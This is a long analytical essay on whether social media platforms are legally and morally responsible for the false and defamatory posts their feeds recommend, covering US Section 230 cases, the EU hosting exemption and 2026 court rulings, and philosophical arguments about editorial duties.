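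An August 2026 ruling may weaken the constitutional protection for recommendations. A federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law that requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing children personalised feeds. The law also limits children to an hour a day of such feeds by default. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, reads the decision as protecting a company's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it, and calls it badly wrong. Treating only the choice to block as expression seems hard to justify, because putting one post at the top of a crowded screen pushes others out of view. The judge was deciding only whether to suspend the law during the case, so later rulings may differ.

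### The American rulings of 2026

In 2022, a white gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket. Survivors and relatives sued social media companies, arguing that they had built addictive products that pushed extreme content at him. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed the suits by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (WGAU, 2026).

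The majority decided the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit on causation, reasoning that the killer's acts were so extraordinary that they broke any link between the platforms' design and the deaths. It did not say whether Section 230 protects recommendations. The court upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230 because the complaints had not specified which features of those services were addictive.

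Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the unsigned majority opinion is only six paragraphs long and leaves many questions open. Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the majority's fourth vote but agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged an addictive design. She also wrote that the court's earlier approval of the "traditional editorial functions" test does little to settle whether the test covers what modern platforms do. Four of the seven judges therefore seem open to a suit by someone directly harmed by a platform's design.

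This would probably not help Berg. She would have little trouble showing causation, since her neighbours think less of her because they read the post, with no crime in between. Her difficulty is that the harm comes from the words. People who sue over addictive design try to avoid Section 230 by arguing that endless scrolling or notifications would have hurt them whatever the posts said, but she can't argue that in a libel claim.

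In August, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for platforms to use Section 230 to end lawsuits early. Meta and TikTok wanted to appeal immediately after a trial judge decided that the law narrowed thousands of claims about harm to young users but did not bar them all. According to the opinion published on FindLaw, the judges held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability" and gives no immunity from being sued, so the companies must wait until the case is over to appeal. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the judges avoided deciding how far Section 230 reaches. EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

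Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal is the law's main benefit, because a small site may delete lawful posts rather than pay for years of litigation. It quotes a 2008 opinion in which the same court warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cope (2026) makes a similar argument for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. Both are right about the cost, but the change is smaller than Techdirt's headline suggests. A trial judge can still dismiss a case early under Section 230, as most would with Berg's. The new rule applies when a judge declines to do so, and a site may then have to pay for a trial it should never have faced.

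A victim abroad can't easily avoid Section 230 by suing in California under her own country's law. In *Doe v. Meta*, another 2026 case, a Ninth Circuit panel refused to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no such immunity, according to the blog post *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. American courts also won't enforce a foreign libel judgment against a platform if it conflicts with Section 230. This matters less to Europeans, because Meta runs Facebook and Instagram in the European Union through an Irish company that they can sue in Europe.

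### The European hosting exemption

If Berg lives in Frankfurt, her complaint to the platform has legal force. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which kept the rule from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a service that stores users' material is not liable for it if it does not know the material is illegal. To avoid damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to keep the exemption. A platform can ignore the hospital's accounts in the United States, but a European court could hold it liable for leaving the post up after receiving them.

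Until 2026, the most a victim could usually do was have the post removed. As Hof explains, she could not get damages for the 100,000 views it already had. Lawyers call this arrangement a safe harbour. It makes small services possible, because a volunteer who runs a server for a few thousand people could not accept liability for every post on it.

Berg also can't demand that the platform check everything its users upload for posts that defame her. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids countries and courts to impose a general duty on such services to monitor what they store, but courts may still order them to deal with specific content. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook. The court ruled that a national court can order a host to remove copies of an illegal post and others with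 equivalent meaning, if the host can find them with automated tools and doesn't have to assess each one itself.

German judges have gone further in a case about a false quotation attributed to Renate Künast, a Green member of parliament. Digital Watch's *German court orders Meta to delete defamatory content* reports that the Frankfurt higher regional court ruled that once Meta knows about a defamatory post, it must also delete others with the same meaning. That would spare Berg from reporting every copy. But these orders come after somebody has established that the accusation is false, and they don't require the platform to check for itself.

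### The judgment of 16 June 2026

The Court of Justice narrowed the exemption in a case about Coyote, a French company whose app collects users' reports of roadside police checks and passes them on to other drivers. French law lets the authorities forbid this for a limited time and area, for example while police search for a terrorist. Coyote argued that it only stored users' reports, and that the ban would force it to monitor them all. The Court joined the case with one about age checks on pornographic websites and decided both on 16 June 2026 (C-188/24 and C-190/24).

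A hosting service keeps its exemption only if it neither knows about the stored information nor controls it, and the Court treated these as independent conditions. García Vidal (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*. A company can exercise control through an algorithm if it decides in advance under what conditions the software will distribute information, even if the process is automatic, nobody at the company has seen the information, and nobody intervenes afterwards to promote or delete it.

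A platform's control over posts can take it outside the exemption even if it doesn't know what they say, because the exemption covers services that consist of storing what users supply. A company that sets rules for who sees which posts, and in what order, does more than store them. If ignorance of the content were always enough to keep the exemption, a company could escape responsibility for a decision by having software make it, even though the company chose the software and its settings.

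The Court added that software does not give the operator control if it only categorises and indexes information to make it easier to find. The operator has control if the algorithm also determines, in the interest of the operator or its service, under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the information spreads.

Coyote's software combined drivers' reports, filtered out those that other information had not confirmed as reliable, and produced traffic information from the rest, according to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*. The Court left it to the French judges to decide whether this amounted to control. If it did, Coyote would lose its exemption from liability partly because it had tried to pass on only reliable reports. The Court's test does not distinguish between ranking for accuracy and ranking for engagement. Under the Digital Services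 Act, a service does not lose the exemption merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith, but that leaves companies unsure whether they would keep it if they demote falsehoods that are legal.

### Narrow and wide readings

Lawyers disagree about how many feeds the judgment affects. *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, reads it narrowly. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court had accepted that a platform can recommend videos based on users' profiles or preferences and remain a host. The June judgment cites that case without overruling it, so Matheson thinks a platform can still make basic recommendations and loses the exemption only if its algorithm goes further in its own interest. The Belgian firm De Bandt also concludes that not every kind of ranking counts as control.

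On the wide reading, most large feeds have lost the exemption. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) tells businesses that a platform exercises control if its algorithm decides which content it publishes, promotes or demotes. The CJEU's press release, *Information society services* (2026), supports this reading. It says that a provider controls information if it uses an algorithm to determine how and in what order that information spreads. It leaves out two limits in the judgment, the exception for indexing and the operator's interest. But the press release is an unofficial summary, and national courts have to follow the judgment.

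The wide reading better fits a feed that ranks by engagement. X lowers the score of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow and gives extra weight to posts whose links people are likely to copy. These settings determine the order of priority, and they serve X's interest in keeping people on the app. X could answer that they also serve users by showing them posts they like. The Court did not say what happens when both sides benefit. The narrow reading makes more sense for a search box or a list in date order. Recommendations based on a user's stated interests fall between the two, and national judges will probably disagree about them until the Court hears another case.

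The judgment also interprets the old directive, not the Digital Services Act. Matheson is unsure whether the Court will apply the same rule under the Act. It probably will, because the Act repeats the exemption in nearly the same words.

Even if the platform lost the exemption, Berg would still have to prove her case under national law, including that the post was unlawful and that the company was responsible for the harm. But the company could no longer defeat her claim just by saying that it didn't know. It would also lose the protection against general monitoring, which Hof and Matheson both read as covering only services that qualify as neutral intermediaries. A national law could then require it to search its users' posts for illegal material.

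Suppose 80,000 people saw the post before Berg complained, and another 20,000 saw it during the two weeks the platform left it up afterward. The size of the audience affects how much harm a victim can prove, though courts don't award damages per view.

| Rule | Views for which the platform might owe damages |
|---|---|
| *Cubby*: liable as a distributor | Up to 20,000 |
| *Stratton Oakmont*: liable as a publisher | Up to 100,000 |
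| Section 230, as read in *Zeran* | None |
| *Anderson*, if applied to libel | Up to 100,000, if the company was at fault |
| European hosting exemption | Up to 20,000 |
| European law without the exemption | Up to 100,000, if national law makes it liable |

Most posts get the bulk of their views in the first day or two, often before the victim has seen them. If liability starts only when the victim complains, it therefore misses most of the harm. Making the company liable for every view gives it a reason to act earlier, but it might respond by refusing to recommend any accusation against a named person, including true ones.

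### Gambling videos and stolen faces

The Court of Justice soon applied its reasoning to YouTube. In *AGCOM v Google Ireland* (C-421/24), the Italian communications regulator had fined Google because videos by five creators broke Italy's ban on promoting gambling. The creators belonged to YouTube's Partner Programme and shared advertising revenue with the company. Matheson reports that before admitting a channel, YouTube looked at its main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and its metadata. The Court ruled that this review gave YouTube knowledge of the channel's essential content, so YouTube could not use the hosting exemption.

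The ruling may matter for news because many people who comment on current events earn money through such programmes. Its approach works less well for libel than for gambling. A reviewer can skim a channel and see that it promotes betting, but could not tell that a video accusing Berg of theft was false without checking the hospital's books. The ruling also penalises a platform for reviewing a channel before paying its owner, although a company that pays people for their videos has a weak claim to be a storage service.

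On 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court applied the June judgment to Meta. Fraudsters had used the name of Finanzfluss, a German financial education brand, and the face of its co-founder Thomas Kehl in advertisements and fake profiles for investment scams on Facebook and Instagram. The company behind the brand said it had reported about 260 cases in August 2024 alone and that Meta took up to 62 days to remove them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman mahkemesi, Meta’yı platformlarındaki "dolandırıcılık amaçlı reklamlar"dan sorumlu tuttu*.

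Meta described itself as a neutral host. Albrecht (2026), in *LG Frankfurt a.M.: Betreiber eines sozialen Netzwerkes haftet für sog. Scam-Ads*, quotes its account of how it selects advertisements. Advertisers choose an audience and make a bid, and Meta's software runs an auction that also uses a quality score. The score takes into account factors such as too much text in an image, sensational language and attempts to bait people into reacting. Meta stressed that it does not assess whether an advertisement is reliable or true, and offered this as evidence of its neutrality.

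The judges were not persuaded. Meta had set the rules of the auction, so it controlled which advertisements people saw, even though advertisers chose the audience and how much to bid. The judges applied the same reasoning to ordinary posts, because users decide what to upload but Meta's ranking determines whose feeds a post appears in and when. They accepted that the ranking might follow users' interests, but found that Meta still had control because it had made the rules. This reasoning comes close to the wide reading and would apply directly to the post about Berg.

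The court ordered Meta to stop distributing the fakes and close variations of them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Meta must also pay damages and disclose how many views each fake received and how much Meta earned from them (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). The view counts would help someone like Berg, who could otherwise only guess how many people had seen the accusation. The judges rejected the plaintiff's copyright claim and its broadest requests, which cited no specific examples.

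The ruling is not final, and Meta was considering legal steps, according to ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026). A higher court could uphold part of the result on narrower grounds because Meta had received so many complaints. It might also treat paid advertisements differently from ordinary posts.

Johnson, who works for an American technology think tank, calls the Frankfurt standard unworkable because a platform can't know about every illegal item its software ranks. She also argues that it punishes the platform instead of the fraudsters. But the judges held that control was enough and did not claim that Meta knew about the fakes. Her practical objection is still good, because a company that is liable for content it doesn't know about has to check in advance or accept the consequences of its mistakes. Meta could check advertisements in advance fairly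 easily, since they arrive with a payment and in much smaller numbers than posts.

An American case from the same year shows how much it matters where a platform is sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action against Meta over advertisements on its platforms. Scammers had also impersonated financial professionals in these advertisements. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the advertisements, as Section 230 required for the suit to proceed.

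In Europe, Berg might also have a claim under data protection law. *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, concerned an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) recounts that the site removed it after she complained, but copies had already spread. The Court of Justice held the site jointly responsible with the advertiser for the woman's personal data, and the hosting exemption did not protect it. Before publishing advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, the site must also check who is placing them. An accusation of theft is not sensitive data in this sense, and a social feed differs from a marketplace, so it is unclear how far the case would help Berg.

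The question of liability is simpler for AI assistants than for feeds. The Munich judges could treat Google's overview as the company's own statement because its software had written the text. A feed leaves the author's words unchanged, so courts have to decide what the platform contributes by ranking them.

### False news that breaks no law

All of these rules apply only if some other law makes the post unlawful. Berg has a claim because the accusation damages an identifiable person. The rumour that the emergency ward is about to close names nobody. In some countries the hospital could sue if the rumour cost it income, but a patient who drove an hour to another hospital because of it would very probably have no claim against anyone.

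Most false news is closer to a rumour than to an accusation. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and six justices agreed that a statement does not lose all constitutional protection just because it is false. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines illegal content by reference to other European and national laws, few of which forbid false news as such. France is a partial exception, since judges there can order the removal of some false claims in the three months before a national election. Where no such law applies, removing a platform's exemption from liability makes no difference, because the platform would not be liable anyway. The EU separately requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks to the public, but that duty does not give a misinformed reader a claim for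 damages.

Newspapers and book publishers also have little legal duty to their readers to be accurate. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice heard the case of an Austrian woman who had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The newspaper had meant minutes, but the Court ruled that an inaccurate newspaper is not a defective product under European law. If courts gave platforms the same liability as newspapers, platforms would have a strong reason to check the accusation against Berg but almost no legal reason to find out whether the ward was closing.

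## Arguments over whether platforms should carry editorial duties

A patient who believed the false rumour about the emergency ward has almost no legal claim against anyone. Somebody may still have done wrong, since many duties are not legally enforceable. Media scholars, philosophers and the companies themselves disagree about whether platforms have the duties of an editor. They also have different duties in mind, and an argument for making platforms correct their mistakes may not justify making them check every post.

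### Five reasons to hold someone responsible

Suppose a local news site copies the rumour from an anonymous post and publishes it as news without calling the hospital. About 2,000 people read it on the site. A platform's software predicts a lot of comments and recommends the story to 90,000 people who don't follow the site. About 400 readers share it, each with 20 friends, which adds 8,000 views and brings the total to 100,000. One of the 400 is Daniel, who wants to warn his neighbours. That night a neighbour who saw Daniel's post has chest pains. He lives five minutes from the hospital but drives an hour to another one, and the delay damages his heart.

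People usually blame someone for an outcome like this for one or more of five reasons.

| Reason | News site | Platform | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the spread | Started it | Added 90,000 views | Added 20 views, one of them the neighbour's |
| Had control | Could hold or withdraw the story | Set the ranking and could lower the story in every feed | Could delete his own post |
| Knew, or should have known | Knew that nobody had called | Knew nothing about this story until the hospital complained | Assumed that the site had checked |
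| Made money | Sold advertising | Sold advertising | Earned nothing |
| Could best prevent the harm | Could have called the hospital | Could have slowed the story and told people who saw it | Could have waited until morning |

Causing harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it, because almost everybody causes some. The political philosopher Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, gives the example of a taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub, where the passenger kills someone in a fight. The driver contributed to the death but could not have foreseen it. Howard holds people responsible only for contributions that were both wrongful and foreseeable. It also matters how one measures a contribution, since Daniel accounts for 0.02% of the views but the neighbour heard the story from him.

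Control matters because a person who sets the rules can change them. Social media companies have answered that software sorts posts without human prejudice. Koene (2016) replies in *Facebook's algorithms give it more editorial responsibility—not less* that the software promotes posts according to values that a designer chose or that come from data the designer selected. The people who set those values, usually the company's bosses, remain responsible for the result.

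Howard's test includes what a company should have known, because otherwise a company could protect itself by never looking. Although the platform did not know that this story was false, it surely knew that its ranking often promotes unconfirmed stories.

Profit is the weakest of the five reasons. A newspaper does nothing wrong by making money from a true story, and working for free doesn't excuse a volunteer who spreads a false one. But profit is relevant to who can fairly be asked to pay for checking.

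The last reason rests on the intuition that whoever has the power and resources to help solve a social problem has a responsibility to do so. *Governing online platforms* (Helberger, Pierson and Poell, 2018) quotes the ethicist Jessica Fahlquist describing this intuition. Taken alone, it would make the richest companies responsible for nearly everything. It works better as a way of assigning responsibility among those who already have some connection with the harm.

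All five reasons apply to the news site, so it is responsible. The platform is harder to judge because it had by far the most influence over how many people saw the story but knew the least about what the story was about.

### What Daniel owed his neighbours

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) contains the main argument against expecting Daniel to have checked, though that expectation seems natural. As Almassi explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), Hardwig noticed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. He could imagine collecting evidence for some of them, but the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to do so for all.

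According to *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), reading all of Wikipedia would take 143 years of full-time work. Checking it would take much longer, and Wikipedia only summarises what people know, in one language.

Almassi accepts that people depend on experts but rejects Hardwig's claim that those who do so have no evidence. If he is right, a reader who trusts a careful newspaper has evidence, because the newspaper's report is a reason to believe the story. Daniel could not find out for himself whether the ward was closing, but he could have asked whether the site was the kind that calls hospitals to check. A feed makes it easy to forget to ask.

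In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy excuses people like Daniel still further. According to the New Books Network, he argues that people act rationally when they defer to their peers and to authorities, and that they are more likely to end up with bad beliefs when their surroundings are "epistemically polluted". A site that looks like a newspaper but doesn't check its stories is a good example. Levy would rather clean up the surroundings than train individuals to reason better. He probably underrates training, since some longer courses in checking news have worked, but most adults will never take one.

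Hardwig and Levy explain why Daniel was entitled to believe the story, or at least why he deserves little blame for believing it. Sharing it was a separate act, because he could have believed that the ward was closing and still kept the story to himself until somebody confirmed it.

On the strictest view, anyone who shares a claim vouches for it. There are good reasons to accept this in Daniel's case. His neighbours saw his name above the story, and some of them will have believed it because they know he is sensible. If he had told them in person, they would have expected him to have a reason for believing it. Libel law similarly treats newspapers as vouching for accusations they repeat.

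But people also share stories to mock them, to complain about them, or to ask whether they are true, and their friends usually understand this. What a person vouches for depends on how their friends would reasonably read the post. Daniel wrote a warning, so he did present the closure as a fact. He might reply that he vouched only for having seen it on a news site and having no reason to doubt it, which was true. That seems a fair defence for the first evening, but he loses it if the hospital denies the story the next day and he leaves his post up.

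Helberger and colleagues, who study media law and platforms, take a position between these two. They argue that people who like or share harmful material, or who see it and don't flag it, are partly responsible for its circulation. But they consider it fair to blame users only when they have enough knowledge, ability and freedom to act differently. They also adopt Fahlquist's principle that the more institutions have done to prevent a problem, the more one can reasonably expect of individuals. If the platform had told Daniel that nobody had confirmed the story, he would have had much less excuse for sharing it as fact.

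### When everyone contributed a little

The neighbour with the damaged heart could complain to everyone involved and get a plausible answer each time. The news site could say that only 2,000 people read the story there and that it published a correction the next day. The platform could say that it wrote nothing and knew nothing. Daniel could say that he told 20 friends what he had read in the news.

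In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute in different ways that it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. Climate change is the standard example. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues, whom Helberger and colleagues cite, define the problem as a "morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility".

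Several people may also contribute to a single decision inside the platform. One engineer may have suggested giving comments a high weight, another built the model that predicts them, and a manager approved the change because users stayed longer in a test. Thompson observed that the people who knew about a defect in an organisation may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it.

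Some of the gap disappears if blame is not treated as a fixed amount to divide. A driver who speeds when the traffic lights fail is no less careless because the lights are broken. Similarly, the news site should have called the hospital whatever the platform did afterwards, and its editor can't pass 90% of the fault to the platform just because the platform supplied 90% of the views.

The 400 people who shared the story are a harder case, because hardly any of them did anything seriously wrong. Howard describes a similar case in which one critical message from a stranger is harmless but thousands harm the recipient. He argues that if the platform had reason to expect so many messages and the senders did not, only the platform did wrong. This reasoning fits the sharers reasonably well. Daniel saw only the story and a button, while the company could see the shares adding up and had decided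 in advance what its software would do with them.

Thompson's remedy was to hold people responsible for how they design an organisation as well as for particular outcomes. At a platform, a named person would have to find out how the ranking treats unconfirmed reports before the company changes a ranking weight. Because finding out would be that person's job, they could not plead ignorance of the effect.

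### The claim that platforms are media companies

Many people who want platforms to have editorial duties begin by arguing over what to call the platforms. In *When Media Companies Insist They're Not Media Companies*, Napoli and Caplan (2016) examine the reasons Google, Facebook and others have given for calling themselves technology companies.

Platforms argue that they are not media companies, partly because they don't produce content. "We don't do our own content," said Eric Schmidt of Google. Napoli and Caplan reply that American cable and satellite television companies began purely as distributors, and the Federal Communications Commission regulated them as media anyway. Schmidt also said that Google was a technology company because three computer scientists ran it. But engineers also ran early radio, at firms such as RCA and Marconi, and broadcasting was an advanced technology at the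 time.

The companies also said that no human editors chose what people saw. This was not entirely true, because Facebook employed journalists on its Trending box at the time. Napoli and Caplan add that engineers make many decisions when they design a ranking, and that newspapers and broadcasters have always tried to work out what audiences want and give it to them. In their view, all these arguments fail because most of the companies earn their money the way media companies do, by providing content to an audience and selling that audience to advertisers.

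Napoli and Caplan suspect that the platforms had other motives for calling themselves technology companies. Investors value technology companies more highly than media companies, which also face more regulation. BuzzFeed and the *Washington Post* have tried calling themselves technology companies too, which suggests how attractive the label is. According to *What Are Media?* (2026), most platforms still prefer it for much the same reasons.

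Napoli and Caplan make a convincing case that platforms belong to the media industry, but this does not give platforms a duty to verify news. American cable companies had to carry some local, public and educational programming and offer political candidates cheaper advertising, but nobody expected them to verify news bulletins before carrying them. Napoli and Caplan also admit that most of the traditional reasons for regulating broadcasters, such as the scarcity of frequencies, don't necessarily apply to platforms.

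The comparison with cable understates the case for platform duties in one respect. A cable company carried a limited number of channels and could assume that each took responsibility for its own mistakes. A platform can't assume this about everything it distributes, because it also carries anonymous accounts that aren't accountable for what they post.

### Six criteria from the Council of Europe

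The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, sought a more nuanced approach than choosing between two labels. Its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2011)7* (2011) advises governments to consider six criteria when deciding whether a service counts as media: whether it intends to act as media, its purpose, its editorial control, its professional standards, how many people it reaches, and what the public expects of it.

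Some criteria count more than others. A service that lacks a media purpose, editorial control or a large audience would probably not qualify as media. A service that doesn't intend to act as media still might, so a company can't avoid the label just by calling itself a technology company. Under the recommendation, an editorial process can be automated, and a company may exercise editorial control without admitting it. Removing a post under a court order does not count as editorial control.

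The platform that promoted the story about the ward would probably qualify, since it distributes news to a mass audience and controls the order in which stories appear. It does badly on professional standards, which include truthfulness and a way of handling complaints. The recommendation is less helpful for companies that, like those behind most large feeds, have an editor's power without following any editorial practices.

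Its most useful idea is that responsibility should increase with control. A platform that only stores the story for people who look for it has little responsibility. One that recommends it to 90,000 people has more, and one that writes its own headline for it, as Facebook's Trending team did, has still more. Posting in public doesn't make users media, so Daniel would not have an editor's duties.

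The recommendation is not binding on any government. It also gives media companies protections along with duties, such as the right to keep sources confidential, and calls for governments to interfere as little as possible.

### Jeffrey Howard's argument from complicity

Howard thinks the debate about whether platforms are publishers was misguided from the start. He doesn't believe they are, but he argues that any company has duties because it can harm or protect people. He derives several such duties, each more demanding than the last.

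The least demanding duty is a duty of rescue. Someone who passes a drowning child and can easily save her must do so, and similarly, a company that learns of a dangerous post and can easily remove it must remove it. The passer-by doesn't have to arrange for someone to watch the water, so a duty of rescue requires a platform to act on complaints but not to search for dangerous posts.

Howard bases the next duty on owning the place where people do wrong. A parking garage owner who refuses to install lights is partly to blame for the robberies there. The owner has to take reasonable steps but doesn't have to prevent every crime, since that would mean closing the garage and depriving the public of parking. Howard argues that platforms similarly must actively look for harmful posts and delete them, though they can't be expected to find them all.

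Howard argues that amplifying a harmful post is worse than hosting it, and compares a company that does so to a dealer who sells a terrorist a bigger weapon. He counts as amplification any visibility beyond what a post would get from followers and people searching for it. For the story about the ward, that means roughly the 90,000 recommended views. Amplifying a post can also crowd out replies to it, such as the hospital's denial.

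Howard's argument covers misinformation that endangers people, including false reports of a threat. A false report that an emergency ward is closing seems to qualify, even if the site published it out of laziness rather than malice. But the argument works best for posts that a moderator can recognise by reading them, such as incitement to violence. A moderator can't tell whether the ward story is true by reading it, so a duty to find and delete such stories is very hard to carry out. A duty not to amplify them is easier, because a company can check whether anyone has confirmed a report without knowing whether it is true. Howard says that reducing a post's reach may be enough when the post becomes harmful only through amplification.

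Campbell (2026) goes further and argues that social media companies have a duty to remove misinformation. He points to harm to people's well-being, democratic institutions, and the information environment, as well as harm from the way platforms arrange people's choices. His definition of misinformation includes anything misleading as well as anything false. Under that definition, a platform might have had to remove the *Chicago Tribune*'s accurate story about the doctor who died after a vaccination, only because it lacked context.

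### Whitney on the comparison with editors

The companies have claimed to be like newspapers when it suited them. *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy* (Whitney, 2018) describes how Google, after removing 231 websites from its search results, told an American court that its results were constitutionally protected editorial judgments. Yet a Google director told senators in 2017, "We're not a newspaper," and Google told users on its help pages that its search suggestions were not its own statements about their search terms.

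In the comparison Whitney examines, governments may not interfere with how newspapers select and arrange information, so they may not interfere with how search engines do it either. She objects that selecting and arranging may not be why newspapers deserve protection. A grocery store also arranges things to influence people, with the pharmacy at the back and the sweets by the checkout, but few people would call its floor plan an editorial.

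Platforms also differ from newspapers in important ways. Newspapers generally stand behind what they print, while Google, Facebook and Twitter have all disowned their results. A platform can also be compared to a shopping centre that must let students collect signatures, a trustee who has to look after the public's interests, or a town square, and these comparisons lead to other conclusions. Whitney wants judges to ask which similarities matter, given the reasons for protecting speech, and doesn't argue for any of these comparisons herself.

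Whitney was writing about whether American governments can regulate platforms, and she objected to the companies' claim to an editor's freedom. But her objection applies equally to the argument that platforms select news like editors and must therefore check it like editors. People who make that argument also have to explain why selecting news should bring a duty to check it. A newspaper has that duty partly because it chooses a small number of stories and has time to look into them, which isn't true of a platform that ranks hundreds of millions of posts.

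Eric Goldman, replying to Whitney for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that criticizing analogies doesn't settle the constitutional question. The Supreme Court has since accepted part of the comparison between platforms and newspapers in *Moody*. The moral case for platform duties remains, because Howard's argument never relied on that comparison. Causing harm and having control over it are reasons to hold a company responsible whether or not it resembles a newspaper.

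### Too many posts and too many mistakes

The most common practical objection is that nobody could check everything. An essay on amplification for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a 2020 estimate that Facebook flagged more than three million posts a day for possible removal. If verifying each one took two hours, the company would need 750,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week, just to check the flagged posts. That is about eight times the number of people employed by the American newspaper industry.

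This rules out a duty to verify every post, but a platform promotes only some of them. Mr. Gates's newspaper likewise never had to confirm the nine-tenths of the wire copy that it threw away. If one in 10,000 of the flagged posts were about to reach a very large audience, 75 people working at the same speed could check all 300 a day. The real proportion on any platform may be higher, and some claims take days to verify, but the task no longer looks impossible.

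Waiting for confirmation also carries risks. If the ward really were about to close and a platform held the story back overnight, patients would drive there and find it shut. A sensible duty would have to depend on both the harm a false story could do and the harm of delaying a true one.

A platform that tries to remove falsehoods will also remove true reports, and many of them if most posts are true. Suppose a platform has a million news posts, of which 2% are false, and its software classifies 90% of both true and false posts correctly. The software catches 18,000 of the 20,000 false posts, but it also flags 98,000 of the 980,000 true ones, so about 84% of the posts it flags are true.

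Platforms have made embarrassing mistakes in deciding what to remove. In 2016 Facebook drew criticism for removing a post with the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War, while the German government was complaining that the company removed hateful posts too slowly. Helberger and colleagues also mention pictures of breastfeeding and of victims of state violence, and the Knight essay adds photographs that documented war crimes, which are evidence as well as news. The essay puts Facebook's errors at about 300,000 a day.

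These are good reasons to avoid deleting posts on suspicion. They are weaker reasons to keep recommending those posts, because people can still find a post that isn't recommended, and the company can recommend it later if it proves true. But an author may never learn that the software has held a post back, which makes a mistake harder to challenge. The Knight essay also doubts that removal works, comparing it to whack-a-mole. Companies pay people to delete bad posts while their own ranking encourages more of them. That would be a reason to change the ranking even if moderators never made mistakes.

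### Who would decide what is true

The idea of platforms judging the truth alarms many people who distrust them. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that Facebook did not want to be an arbiter of truth. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about governments. It accepts that large platforms may be biased but argues that government interference with their decisions violates the companies' rights and makes the problem worse.

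According to Howard, the philosopher Matthew Kramer objects to the companies' own rules because he thinks the big platforms have become public forums and must be as neutral as a government in running them. Howard replies that Facebook would then have to allow pornography and spam. He adds that opinion pages and television debates are also important to public life, yet nobody asks their editors to be neutral between all views, and that a platform, unlike a government, can't put anyone in prison.

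That last point is true but doesn't fully answer the concern. Tech Policy Press' *The Word Censorship Has an Actual Meaning* defends content moderation, but it treats censorship as a moral matter as well as a legal one, in which one group decides how another may express itself. A company that dominates a country's feeds can do this without police. Whitney also points out that leaving a platform is hard for users, who often move to another large company with similar power.

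Howard thinks officials may press companies to moderate even where they may not force them to. This view seems too permissive. Whitney warns that governments already pressure platforms informally, often out of public view, a practice known as jawboning. A company may not feel free to refuse when an official who could regulate it asks it to bury a story.

A platform with a duty to remove false news must judge whether every disputed story is true. If its duty is instead to avoid promoting serious claims that nobody has confirmed, it only has to find out whether a competent person has checked them, and it can leave the verdict to that person. It would still have to choose whose checks to accept. A list of approved newspapers would have obvious biases, as Facebook found with Trending, and a government that supplied the list would indirectly control the news.

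### The case for publishing without permission

The old gatekeepers kept out much besides falsehoods, as Mr. Gates's notes on his rejected stories showed. In Quillette's *The Case Against Content Moderation* (2024), a writer describes joining the publishing platform Substack after tiring of negotiating with editors and paying submission fees to magazines that sent form rejections. Many people who had no chance of getting into a newspaper now reach readers every day.

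Jarvis's 2018 essay *Platforms Are Not Publishers* makes the argument more broadly. He considers the internet a place for conversation rather than content, and thinks journalists misunderstand it because it has text and pictures like their own products. Most of the harm, he argues, comes from a small number of propagandists, trolls and thieves, and journalists should accept their share of the blame for the state of public debate. Jarvis taught journalism and had also founded a project that Facebook paid for, which the ArtsJournal version of the essay discloses. He is right that one doesn't check a conversation before allowing it. People have always asked their friends about rumours, as Daniel does when he asks whether the ward is closing.

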